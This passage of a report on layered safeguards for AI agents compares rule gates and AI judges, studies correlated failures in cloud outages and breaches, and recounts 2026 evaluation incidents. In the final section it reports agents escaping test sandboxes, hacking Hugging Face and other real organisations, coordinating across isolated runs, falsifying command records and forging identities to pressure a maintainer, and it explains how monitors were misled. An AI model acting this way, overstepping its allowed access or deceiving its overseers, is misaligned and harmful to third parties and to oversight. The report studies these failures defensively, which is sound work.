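*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), the project's second report, offers an explanation for the pack's limits. Some actions can be recognised from their text, such as a command to erase a whole disk, but others look the same whether or not they are harmful. An engineer fixing a fault and a thief may use the same command to read a stored password, so a pattern that blocks the thief also blocks the engineer. On the external collection, the cloud pack raised the share of correct verdicts from 48% to 56%, but the share did not change for databases, system monitoring or software supply chains.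 Four judges each got about 84% to 85% right.

Fixed rules and AI judges work well together where the rules are already strong. In the same report's results on the independent collection, adding a judge that could intervene only when it was confident reduced the miss rate from 6.1% for the rules alone to 0.9%. The false alarm rate stayed at 2.1%.

### Referrals to a human

The judge GPT-5.5 referred 47 harmful actions to a person, far more than any other layer did. It missed 1.4% of harmful actions if referrals count as catches, easily the best result among the judges, but an ordinary 9.8% if referrals count as misses.

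Whether referrals count as catches or misses also changes how useful a stack of judges appears. All four judges together missed 19 harmful actions when referrals counted as misses, but 5 when they counted as catches. With referrals counted as catches, the rules paired with a single judge missed between 2 and 10, so most of those pairs no longer beat the full panel. Of the 21 new catches the table credits to a fourth judge, 8 were GPT-5.5's referrals. The apparent advantage of pairing GPT-5.5 with another vendor's judge also roughly halved when Yang counted referrals as misses.

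Neither way of scoring referrals is correct for every company. A referral is close to a catch if trained staff read it before the action runs, but closer to a miss if the agent continues after a delay or users approve requests without reading them. Yang had no data on human reviewers and reported both scores.

Jing faced the same choice when testing whether models would follow an instruction to seek approval before dangerous actions. The main results count a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that a lone agent might approve its own request. Scored this way, GPT-6 Astra permitted all 59 disguised dangerous commands. But it asked for approval in about a third of all its calls, dangerous and harmless, so a system with an attentive human reviewer could have done much better than the 100% figure suggests.

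### The model that answered

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges, but the provider substituted Claude Opus 4.8 in 50 of that judge's 112 batches. The older model judged 79% of the harmful actions in the external collection but only 32% of those in the internal one, so comparing this judge's results between the collections also partly compares the two models.

Yang had planned to analyse only the batches answered by the more common version. That would have discarded half of the harmful actions, so Yang kept them all and reported the two versions separately as a check. The rules showed no clear correlation with either version.

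Yang then repeated the experiment with fixed model versions and confirmed the version on every call. Individual miss rates changed a great deal:

- Sonnet 5 had missed 95 harmful actions in the main experiment, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in the repeat.
- Opus 4.8 missed 72 in the repeat, compared with 48 in an older set of verdicts recorded under the same version name.
- Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 76 of the 379 harmless actions in the repeat, compared with 6 in the older set.

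The last two shifts occurred with no known change of model. Smaller batches and somewhat different instructions may each have contributed. A company that tests a judge once and then changes its prompt could see shifts of this size.

The pattern of joint failure was much more stable than the performance of each judge. When referrals counted as misses, pairs of judges in the repeat scored 1.20 to 1.37 equivalent layers, and pairs of rules and a judge scored 1.88 to 2.18. The difference between the two kinds of pair persisted despite large changes in how well each judge performed, which is some of the best evidence in the study that the difference is real.

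### Rules that do more than match text

Yang's rules check the same text as the judges. Rules about permissions or the origin of data use other information, so they might overlap with a judge even less. No published experiment appears to have counted how often such rules and an AI judge miss the same harmful actions, and Yang says rules other than text patterns still need to be measured. More broadly, *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) calls it a key unanswered question whether an agent's protection layers fail independently enough to provide real assurance. Four related experiments give partial evidence.

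*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared a simple rule with AI judges on simulated airline and retail customer service. The rule checked whether the agent had changed the database during a task that called for no change, such as a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. In a sample of 120 conversations, people identified 11 forbidden changes. The rule caught all 11, while the basic judge approved 10 or 11 of them, even after reading the full conversation. The strongest judge approved six. When given the policy document, that judge caught all 11 but also rejected most of the conversations in which the agent had acted correctly.

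The rule's perfect score partly reflects how forbidden changes were defined, because the definition included the fact that the rule checks. Among all 53 conversations in which the agent had wrongly changed or failed to change something, the rule caught 24 and the basic judges caught between 6 and 9. The rule also needs someone to specify beforehand whether each task should change the database, which may be most of the work in a real service. The experiment shows how much one reliable fact can add, but it compared methods for assessing finished conversations and did not run them together as a stack.

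*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) comes closer to combining data-flow rules with a judge. Like CaMeL and FIDES, it tracks where each value in a tool call came from. In the version with fixed rules, the rules allow or block the clear cases, an allowlist approves some of the doubtful ones, and a judge decides the remaining 31%.

That system blocked 95.3% of attacks, and the judge alone blocked 95.4%. The judge never assesses actions that the rules allow, so it cannot correct the rules' mistakes. The similar totals therefore don't show that the rules and the judge missed the same attacks, or how many both would have missed. The rules' trust base also includes the agent itself, which reports where each value came from and could report falsely if hijacked.

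*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) reports results less favourable to fixed rules. The study protected groups of cooperating agents with three sets of checks and switched each set on and off. Two sets used a language model. Local monitors read users' messages, tool calls and tool results, and content checks compared messages with each agent's assigned role. The third set applied fixed rules about which agents could communicate, in what format and with what abilities.

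| Checks switched on | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1% |
| Fixed rules | 26.4% |
| Local monitors | 7.8% |
| Local monitors and fixed rules | 7.7% |
| Local monitors and content checks | 5.1% |
| All three | 4.8% |

Here, more checking by a model helped much more than the fixed rules did. In one example, an agent preparing a quiz for a single student received a request that would have exposed every student's records. The request broke none of the rules about routes and formats, and the local monitor also allowed it, but the content check blocked it because the request went beyond the agent's role. This fits Ray's result that a new layer can help by using different information, whether or not it contains a model. The fixed rules may also have been poor, since an AI model wrote them from each benchmark's documentation and sample tasks.

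Jing found a much larger benefit from a deterministic layer that does not depend on how a command is worded. An operating-system sandbox acts when a program tries to use a file, so disguising the file's path in the command makes no difference. Adding a simulated sandbox to the fullest version of the rule gate reduced the success rate of the rewritten commands from 30.8% to 7.7%. The combination also blocked 11.1% of harmless tasks, largely because the gate and the sandbox had different lists of folders the agent could change.

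Jing then ran a subset of the commands against the real sandbox, and five took effect, or 7.6% of those it could evaluate. The simulation had correctly predicted the number but none of the specific commands. One of the five deleted a file on another disk, where the sandbox restricted writing but not deletion. In a direct comparison on 88 commands, the real sandbox stopped 45 that ran when it was off.

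## Cloud outages and break-ins that disabled several controls at once

Yang, Jing and the other experimenters measured misses, but the best evidence about outages comes from cloud companies, which often publish detailed accounts of serious failures. Official reviews of break-ins add evidence about layers that kept running but let an intruder in.

Such accounts can show how one fault spread, but not how often this happens. Companies write mostly about their most serious failures and seldom about faults that a second layer contained. Some serious outages also have little to do with safeguards. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a change that withdrew some customers' routes to the internet. A collection of joint failures leaves out cases like this, so nobody can use it to estimate the chance that a particular stack will fail.

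### Two linked outages on 12 June 2025

Google checks every request to its cloud services before carrying it out, partly with a program called Service Control, which compares requests with stored policies such as a customer's usage quota. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's full incident report, which traces the outage to a new quota check. Engineers had released the check region by region from 29 May, but its code ran only for a certain kind of policy, and none existed yet. On 12 June an update added one with blank fields, and Google's database copied it to every region within seconds. Service Control could not handle the blank fields, so it crashed worldwide, restarted and crashed again. The gradual release gave no protection because the data that triggered the fault spread almost instantly.

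Google's systems rejected requests that Service Control could not check, so this layer failed closed. *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), Pingoru's archive of Google's updates, lists the affected products, including the services that manage identities and encryption keys, the logging and monitoring services, and two security products. Rented servers that were already running kept running, so an agent on one of them could have continued local work while its owners had trouble reading its logs or changing its permissions. For work already under way, a layer that fails closed on new requests can have much the same effect as one that fails open.

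Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and disabled the faulty check within forty. One large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because the restarting copies of Service Control overloaded the database they all read. Google posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began, because its status page had gone down too. Some customers also ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and lost it during the outage.

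Cloudflare's outage began three minutes after Google's. Cloudflare relays and protects traffic for many websites and sells login and network controls to companies. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) explains that many Cloudflare products read settings and login data from one internal store, Workers KV. The store depended partly on an outside cloud provider, which failed. The report doesn't name the provider, though the timing suggests Google. Cloudflare had also removed a storage provider while redesigning the store, which left a gap in its redundancy.

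For almost two and a half hours, about 90% of requests to the store failed. Some of the controls that depended on it failed open, and others failed closed.

| Control | During the outage | Failed open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Access, which decides who may open a company's applications | rejected every login that relied on a person's identity | closed |
| Gateway, a proxy for employees' internet traffic | refused connections because it could not look up identities | closed |
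| Logs of commands in remote sessions | open sessions did not save them | open |
| Turnstile, which separates people from bots | staff switched off part of the check, so a valid token could work more than once | partly open, by choice |
| Workers AI, which runs AI models for customers | answered no requests | depends on the customer's software |
| Logins by service token, certificate or network address | kept working | neither |
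| Web firewall and most domain-name lookups | kept working | neither |

Programs usually log in with service tokens or certificates, so a coding agent could have kept its access through Cloudflare while the engineers supervising it lost theirs. If the company's AI judge ran on Workers AI, the judge would have stopped too. Administrators also lost an emergency override for disconnecting devices from Cloudflare's network, which depended on the same store.

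Even a rare outage matters if the layers fail open. One outage of this length each year would cover 0.028% of the year. While running, three layers that each miss 5% of harmful actions, independently of one another, would together miss 0.0125%. If harmful actions arrived evenly through the year, about 70% of those that got past the stack would do so during the outage. An attacker who knew about the outage could push that share higher.

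Cloudflare has since rebuilt the store, as Robinson and Trautmann, in *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance*, describe.

### Data files that crashed the monitor and everything around it

A safeguard can itself be the common cause of several failures. CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors computers for attacks. Part of it runs inside the Windows kernel, where it can observe and block activity across the whole system, but a crash there stops the machine. On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent new detection content to Windows machines running Falcon version 7.11 or later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

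CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why those machines crashed. Detection patterns of this type could refer to 21 facts about an event, but Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier patterns and the 12 automated test cases accepted any value for the last fact, so Falcon never checked it. A new pattern required Falcon to check it, and Falcon tried to read memory beyond the end of the list.

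A separate validation program had approved the file, but it relied on the same definition, which listed 21 facts, so it shared the mistake it was meant to catch. A guard model and a policy engine similarly share any gap in the policy text they both rely on. CrowdStrike also had no staged rollout for such files, which could have revealed the problem on a few machines first.

These patterns used fixed text matching, and CrowdStrike distinguishes them from the AI models that Falcon also contains. A layer can bring down the others on its machine whether or not it uses an AI model. If the anomaly detector in the running example worked like Falcon, a bad file would stop the agent and all five layers on its machine. The agent could do no harm or useful work there, and only the external identity provider would still be running. CrowdStrike took ten days to get about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations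 back online.

Cloudflare had a similar failure on 18 November 2025, this time involving its bot detector, which uses a trained model to score each request. Every few minutes, Cloudflare sends its whole network a file listing the model's inputs. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions that made a query return duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 inputs, but the duplicates pushed the file past the detector's limit of 200. The proxy that carries Cloudflare's traffic crashed when it loaded the file.

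The same proxy applies customers' firewall rules and protects them against floods of traffic. The rules themselves were sound, but they ran in the same program as the detector, so they stopped working for the affected traffic when the detector failed. Workers KV and Access also depended on the proxy, and new logins failed. Access failed closed, sending every failed login to an error page, while people who had already logged in kept their access. Most customers could not sign in to Cloudflare's control panel because its login page relied on Turnstile, which had also failed.

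Some traffic still went through an older version of the proxy, which loaded the same bad file without crashing. That version gave every request a score of zero, which marked it as a likely bot, so customers who blocked bots turned away many real visitors. Customers whose rules didn't use the scores were unaffected. If a score of zero had meant "certainly human", the same fault would have let every bot past those rules. A guard model that returns "safe" when its settings fail to load would have the same weakness.

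Because the older version responded differently, engineers could reduce the disruption by moving Workers KV and Access back to it at 13:05 UTC, almost an hour and a half before they deployed a correct file.

The engineers had at first suspected an attack. Only part of the database had the new permissions, so some versions of the file were good, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page also went down, even though it ran on another company's systems and did not depend on Cloudflare. That turned out to be a coincidence, but responders can lose time by assuming that simultaneous failures always have a common cause.

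### Two controllers with the same mistake

On 20 October 2026, a data centre serving Google's London region lost power after an underground cable failed outside the site. The site had two main power feeds, batteries that lasted about five minutes, diesel generators, and two controllers that could start the generators (Google Cloud, 2026). Staff had disconnected the second feed for repairs, so the whole site depended on the feed that failed.

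The voltage sensors were on the supply side of the open switch, where the disconnected feed was still live. The active and standby controllers ran identical logic and read the same sensors, so both registered a healthy supply and neither started the generators. Staff then tried to switch the site to another supply remotely, but the control system blocked them because of the same misleading reading. By the time they connected a standby line, the batteries had run out.

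Customers' services took about six hours to recover. Google divides each region into zones so that if one fails, the others keep working. The other zones kept their power, but the diverted work overloaded them, and some regional services still needed records stored in the zone that had lost it. Managed databases with a standby copy in another zone did switch over successfully, unless their shared storage had also failed.

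A second controller with different logic and its own sensors might have started the generators. Running one AI judge twice on the same log also lacks this independence, because both runs use the same judge and the same data.

### A stolen key that one customer noticed

During a break-in, a layer may keep running but make wrong decisions. In May 2023, a hacking group linked to China began reading email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the official US account.

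The group forged login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. The key should not have worked for business and government mailboxes, but it did because of a flaw in how Exchange Online checked tokens. Together, the key and the flaw gave access to almost any Exchange Online account. They formed a minimal cut set with two members, both in Microsoft's part of the trust base. The intruders reached mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

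The identity check was running and accepted the forged tokens as genuine, so it made no difference whether it failed open or closed. State Department staff detected the intrusion through a different kind of layer. They had recorded which applications normally opened mailboxes and written rules that flagged departures from this pattern. One rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts in mid-June. It had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have passed as normal, but staff investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten more days to discover that the tokens were forged.

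The rule worked because it used different information from the identity check. The intruders could use a forged token to pass as someone else, but reading a mailbox still left an entry in the log. The US cybersecurity agency CISA concluded that they could not have avoided creating those entries. Microsoft's records also helped identify forgeries after it cancelled the key. Its own systems no longer signed anything with that key, so any token that carried the signature had to be forged.

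This second layer was only partly independent, since the log still came from Microsoft. It also detected the intruders late, because they had been reading mail since at least mid-May. Few other victims, if any, had the log, because Microsoft included it only in a premium licence. Microsoft could switch it on for them after the break-in but could not recover entries it had never collected. At the Commerce Department, Microsoft first dated the data theft to 21 June, but logs it provided later showed access from 6 June.

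An earlier outage helped keep the stolen key valid. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after a major cloud outage linked to that process. It had no automatic warning about old keys. Stopping the replacements reduced the risk of another outage but prolonged Microsoft's exposure to the stolen key. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained the key.

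### A flaw that could have left no record

State's log analysis helped because the log still worked when the identity check failed. In July 2025 a Dutch security researcher, Dirk-jan Mollema, found a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider for organisations, that could have defeated both identity checks and logging, according to iTnews' *Actor auth tokens gave Global Admin access across Azure Entra ID tenants*. MITRE's official record of the flaw, *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability*, classes it as improper authentication.

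Mollema's account, *One Token to rule them all* (2025), describes special tokens that let one Microsoft service act for a user inside another. An old interface to Entra ID did not properly check which organisation such a token came from, so someone with a token from one organisation could have acted as any user, including the most powerful administrators, at almost any other. The login restrictions that organisations can add in Entra ID did not apply to these tokens, and nobody could cancel a token during the 24 hours it lasted.

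Issuing these tokens created no log entry, and neither did using the old interface to read an organisation's user records, settings and device keys. Changes usually were logged, but the entries would have looked like a real administrator's work to anyone who didn't know what to look for. An anomaly detector that relied on Entra ID's logs therefore couldn't have detected the reading, and the entries it had for the changes would have been misleading.

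Microsoft fixed the flaw three days after Mollema reported it and found no sign of abuse in its internal records. Customers had no comparable logs to check whether anyone had read their data. Separate signing keys may have limited the danger. Microsoft's clouds for particular countries use their own, and Mollema thinks tokens from the ordinary cloud would probably not have worked there, but had no access to test this.

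These two cases are a reason for the coding agent's company to log actions at the database as well as at the identity provider, and to store the two logs separately. A database can record a deletion no matter how the agent got its token.

### What an outside provider adds to the risk

Moving the identity provider back onto the agent's machine would be worse, since the agent might take it over. But an outside provider brings outages of its own, and several occurred within two weeks in November 2026:

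- On 9 November, the identity provider Okta had login failures in one group of customers, which also affected applications that use Okta for sign-in, according to outages.live's *Okta* (2026).
- On 10 November, a database company and a data-security company each had login trouble because an outside authentication service had failed, as Pingoru's *Materialize* (2026) and Pingoru's *Cyera* (2026) record. Their notices came 12 minutes apart, but neither named its provider, so they may not have shared one.
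- On 13 November, an online-learning company had sign-in failures that it attributed to a disruption at Microsoft, according to Pingoru's *CYPHER Learning* (2026).

Customers may not know which providers their suppliers depend on. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, lists a November Microsoft outage first and names OpenAI among those affected. A company that bought its identity service from Microsoft and its AI judge from OpenAI could still have both exposed to one failure. The severity would depend on what OpenAI lost, since an AI company's models can keep running while its office software is down.

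Existing sessions often survive such outages. The database company Materialize warned of trouble with logins and new connections. In Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, people who had already logged in to Access kept their sessions. An agent with an open session may therefore keep working while nobody can log in to stop it.

A backup login method that works in one outage may fail in the next. Service tokens kept working when Cloudflare's store failed in June 2025. On 19 November 2026, according to outages.live's *Cloudflare* (2026), a new release of Access left one field out of its service tokens, and applications that checked tokens strictly could reject them. More lenient applications would have been unaffected, but lenient checks can also accept tokens that a stricter check would refuse, as happened with Exchange Online in 2023 and the old Entra ID interface in 2025.

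### Locking out the people who must respond

Cloudflare protects its own systems with its own login products, so an outage can lock out the engineers who need to fix it. Cloudflare says its emergency logins used to cover only a handful of people and gave them few tools. It has since built backup authorisation for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff took part in a drill on 7 April 2026. Like other recovery procedures, these backup routes add to the trust base.

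Operators may not keep a layer closed for long. In the June 2025 outage, Cloudflare's staff loosened Turnstile so it wouldn't block visitors. Hartman and Desai also report that a little over an hour into the outage, the Gateway team began working to relax rules that needed identity information. The financial pressure to restore access can be severe. Haranas cites an estimate from the software company New Relic that a high-impact outage costs a business an average of $1.85 million an hour. A layer designed to fail closed may therefore be partly open by the time an attacker learns of the outage.

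After its own June outage, Google promised to redesign Service Control to fail open, so that requests can continue when a check breaks, according to the report on Ventrata's page. This is reasonable for a quota check, because some customers would probably just use more than their share for a while. But if a check on who may delete data failed open, anyone could delete it. Google did not specify which checks would fail open.

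The coding agent's company has to decide which kinds of action to allow when a control is down. If the policy engine is down, the agent can probably go on reading public documentation, but it should not be able to delete a production database. The command that stops the agent needs to work even when the identity provider, the proxy and the logs are all unavailable.

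## AI agents that crossed test boundaries in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organisations during tests of the agents' hacking skills. These incidents are the best public evidence of how layered safeguards perform against a capable agent. However, the testers had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, so the agents faced fewer layers than they would in ordinary products.

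OpenAI's agents broke through a test boundary, Anthropic's agents found one that somebody had left open by mistake, and AISI's agents misused internet access that AISI had given them on purpose.

### One service behind several of OpenAI's layers

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access. The agents installed software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted inside its research network. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, using login credentials that people had exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of its production servers and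 downloaded four private code repositories.

| Layer | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sandboxes | stop agents from communicating | agents left messages for each other in Artifactory |
| Virtual machine around the sandbox | confine each agent | two agents gained full control inside theirs |
| Outbound network controls | block the internet | blocked a direct attempt, but agents got out through Artifactory |
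| Safeguards used in OpenAI's products | block dangerous requests and actions | not in use during the test |
| Security monitoring | alert staff to intrusions | raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but staff shut ExploitGym down only after the third |

The network barrier and the separation between agents both had Artifactory in their trust base, so flaws in that one service undermined both. OpenAI could have noticed this on 5 July, when its staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. The staff rebuilt the service, removed a credential that the agents shared and blocked the known flaws. Less than two days after the rebuilt version came online, agents used it to reach the internet again. Fixing individual flaws had left Artifactory as a single point of failure, and OpenAI later removed it from that research environment.

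The agents also shared what they found. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimates that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. When agents share credentials, one agent's success can let hundreds of others past the same safeguard. The damage can also outlast a single run. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access.

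OpenAI's monitoring detected trouble well before the attack, but the people who received the warnings did not stop the tests. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. After the alert on 27 June, responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The leaders responsible for incident response did not see the message board's significance. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals.

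OpenAI estimates that the monitor it now uses to read agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That may be right, but staff had received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the test continue. OpenAI now also expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, which addresses inaction after an alert more directly than the monitor does. A METR review in October 2026 found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring.

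The agents also tried to tamper with the evidence that monitors use. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two findings may concern different copies of the record. If a monitor relies on a record that the agent can alter, the monitor's trust base includes the agent.

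### A network barrier that was never closed

Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs in response to OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found, and a fourth became known in August. In all four, a Claude model had to find a piece of secret information in a fictional company's network, in an environment built by the testing company Irregular. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

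In one incident, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

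The misconfiguration disabled the network barrier and undermined other protections that depended on it. Anthropic had considered it safe to run the models without their usual safeguards because it believed the environment was sealed. It also told the models this in their prompts, which gave them a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. For most evaluations of this kind, Anthropic reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concludes that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", which was the configuration.

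The false statement in the prompts does not fully explain the models' behaviour. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training, but revised this view in a longer assessment published in September. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. When the researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model acknowledged the possibility more often but attacked about as often.

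Explicit statements were better at stopping the models. In replays where the output included a statement that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued the upload by its original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated alternative. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real but assumed that it had permission. A notice on the target system forbidding access cut the share of replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company from 69% to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

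Such instructions can quickly become less effective. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when the reminder was the most recent message, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since reading it. The model's own caution was therefore a weak layer of protection, and the prompts had weakened it further. Anthropic now asks testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment.

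Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI incident at Irregular, the same testing partner, closely resembled Anthropic's. A source told Axios that the environments had internet access to make the tests realistic, but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. On that account, the open connection resulted partly from a disagreement about what the test should allow. Two developers that use the same outside partner's environment can therefore fail for the same reason, even if their models and monitors have nothing in common.

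### Which monitors would have caught the attacks

Anthropic later ran three existing kinds of monitor on records of the first three incidents, and the monitors gave different results for the same events.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block hacking requests | would have blocked the run | would have blocked the run | would have blocked the run |
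| Auto mode's AI judge | blocked 66% of actions | blocked 55% of actions | blocked 7% of actions |
| Monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards | flagged about 1% of actions | flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | flagged the incident |

The transcript monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the transcript, the share of flagged actions rose to about 50%. But the same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning.

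Auto mode's judge does not read the agent's explanations. Unlike the transcript monitor, it would probably have stopped Mythos 5 but mostly missed the research model, perhaps because its instructions told it to allow intended hacking exercises. Together, the two would have caught all three incidents, even though both are language models from the same company. In this small example, the layers complement each other because they use different information, but three incidents are far too few to estimate how often both would miss the same incident.

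The classifiers' perfect record overstates how well they detect escapes, because they reacted to prompts that openly described a hacking exercise. They also flagged many actions that the models took before reaching the internet. They would have ended the permitted exercise along with the attack, so testers switch them off. Anthropic has since built monitors to detect attempts to escape a test environment, and reports that these reliably catch the behaviour in the incidents. Anthropic already knew what had happened when it tested the monitors, so they may do less well on an unfamiliar kind of escape.

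### Access wider than authority

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a simulated hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times in July with seven models. AISI gave the agents open internet access, partly so they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent created false identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

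AISI's virtual machines kept the agents out of its other systems, and no agent tried to break out of the machines. The agents did harm through an internet connection they were allowed to use. It gave them access to the whole internet, but AISI intended them to use it only for the challenge. AISI did not include that limit in the network settings or the instructions because it did not think models with alignment training needed such instructions.

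Network rules that allowed downloads but blocked posting might have stopped some of the actions, whereas a stronger sandbox would not have helped. AISI is now building finer network controls. The allowlist in the running example also doesn't distinguish downloads from posts, because it checks only the destination.

People prevented the worst outcome. The project's maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected that a file was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases a worse outcome was narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

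Anthropic disclosed milder cases in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- getting around limits in the tool that Claude uses to fetch web pages.

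Some of the cases involved US government websites. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers these actions much less severe than the earlier incidents, but it has still cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Fewer decisions now depend on the model's judgement, but the tests are less like the conditions in which people use the models.

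### Impossible tasks and missing exits

Many of these agents were working on tasks they could not complete as intended. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Several of Anthropic's models could not reach their intended targets. In some AISI runs, a mistake in the prompt made the agent believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task's limits, although agents also misbehaved in runs without this mistake.

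A broken task can act as a common cause without disabling any layer. It gives an agent a reason to keep looking for other ways to complete the task, so every layer faces more attempts to get past it. OpenAI found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to join the message board.

Giving a model a working way to end its task can relieve some of this pressure. In the fourth Anthropic incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command failed because of a second misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times and eventually broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic later replayed the internal research model's run from the point where its target had gone down, but gave it a clear way to end the task without penalty. The model ended the task within four turns in every replay.

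### How long the failures went unnoticed

| Activity | Began | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 attacks a third party | January | Anthropic, in August |
| Earliest of Anthropic's other three incidents | April | Anthropic, in late July |
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its agents on 20 July |
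| Agents act against outsiders in AISI's test | 25 July | AISI, on 28 July |
| Mythos 5's package appears on PyPI | not published | PyPI's security systems removed it within an hour |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) highlights that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems triggered its alert on 19 July, but that activity was not part of the attack. Staff linked the agents to the attack the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere.

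AISI also detected its incident indirectly, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network that an agent was using to avoid restrictions on GitHub. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. It was not monitoring the evaluation itself in real time, so an agent that used an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

Anthropic's incidents lasted longest because an open connection does not crash a test or raise an alarm. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions either. The first search also missed some transcripts, including those of the January incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

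### Fixed boundaries or better monitors

These incidents may show that fixed boundaries matter more than monitors. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Monitoring failed in two other ways: OpenAI's staff received alerts but let the tests continue, and a model's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors. A closed connection blocks an agent even if staff don't act on an alert or the agent misleads a monitor.

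The opposing reading is that a fixed boundary stops only what its configuration blocks. Anthropic relied for months on a barrier that did not exist. OpenAI's network controls blocked direct connections, but OpenAI also gave the agents a service that could reach the internet for them. In AISI's test, the boundary worked as configured and still allowed the harm.

The evidence supports starting with a narrow boundary and checking it by separate means. A correctly closed connection would have prevented Anthropic's incidents more simply than any monitor, but monitors, later reviews and outsiders revealed the failures. Anthropic now wants its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access.

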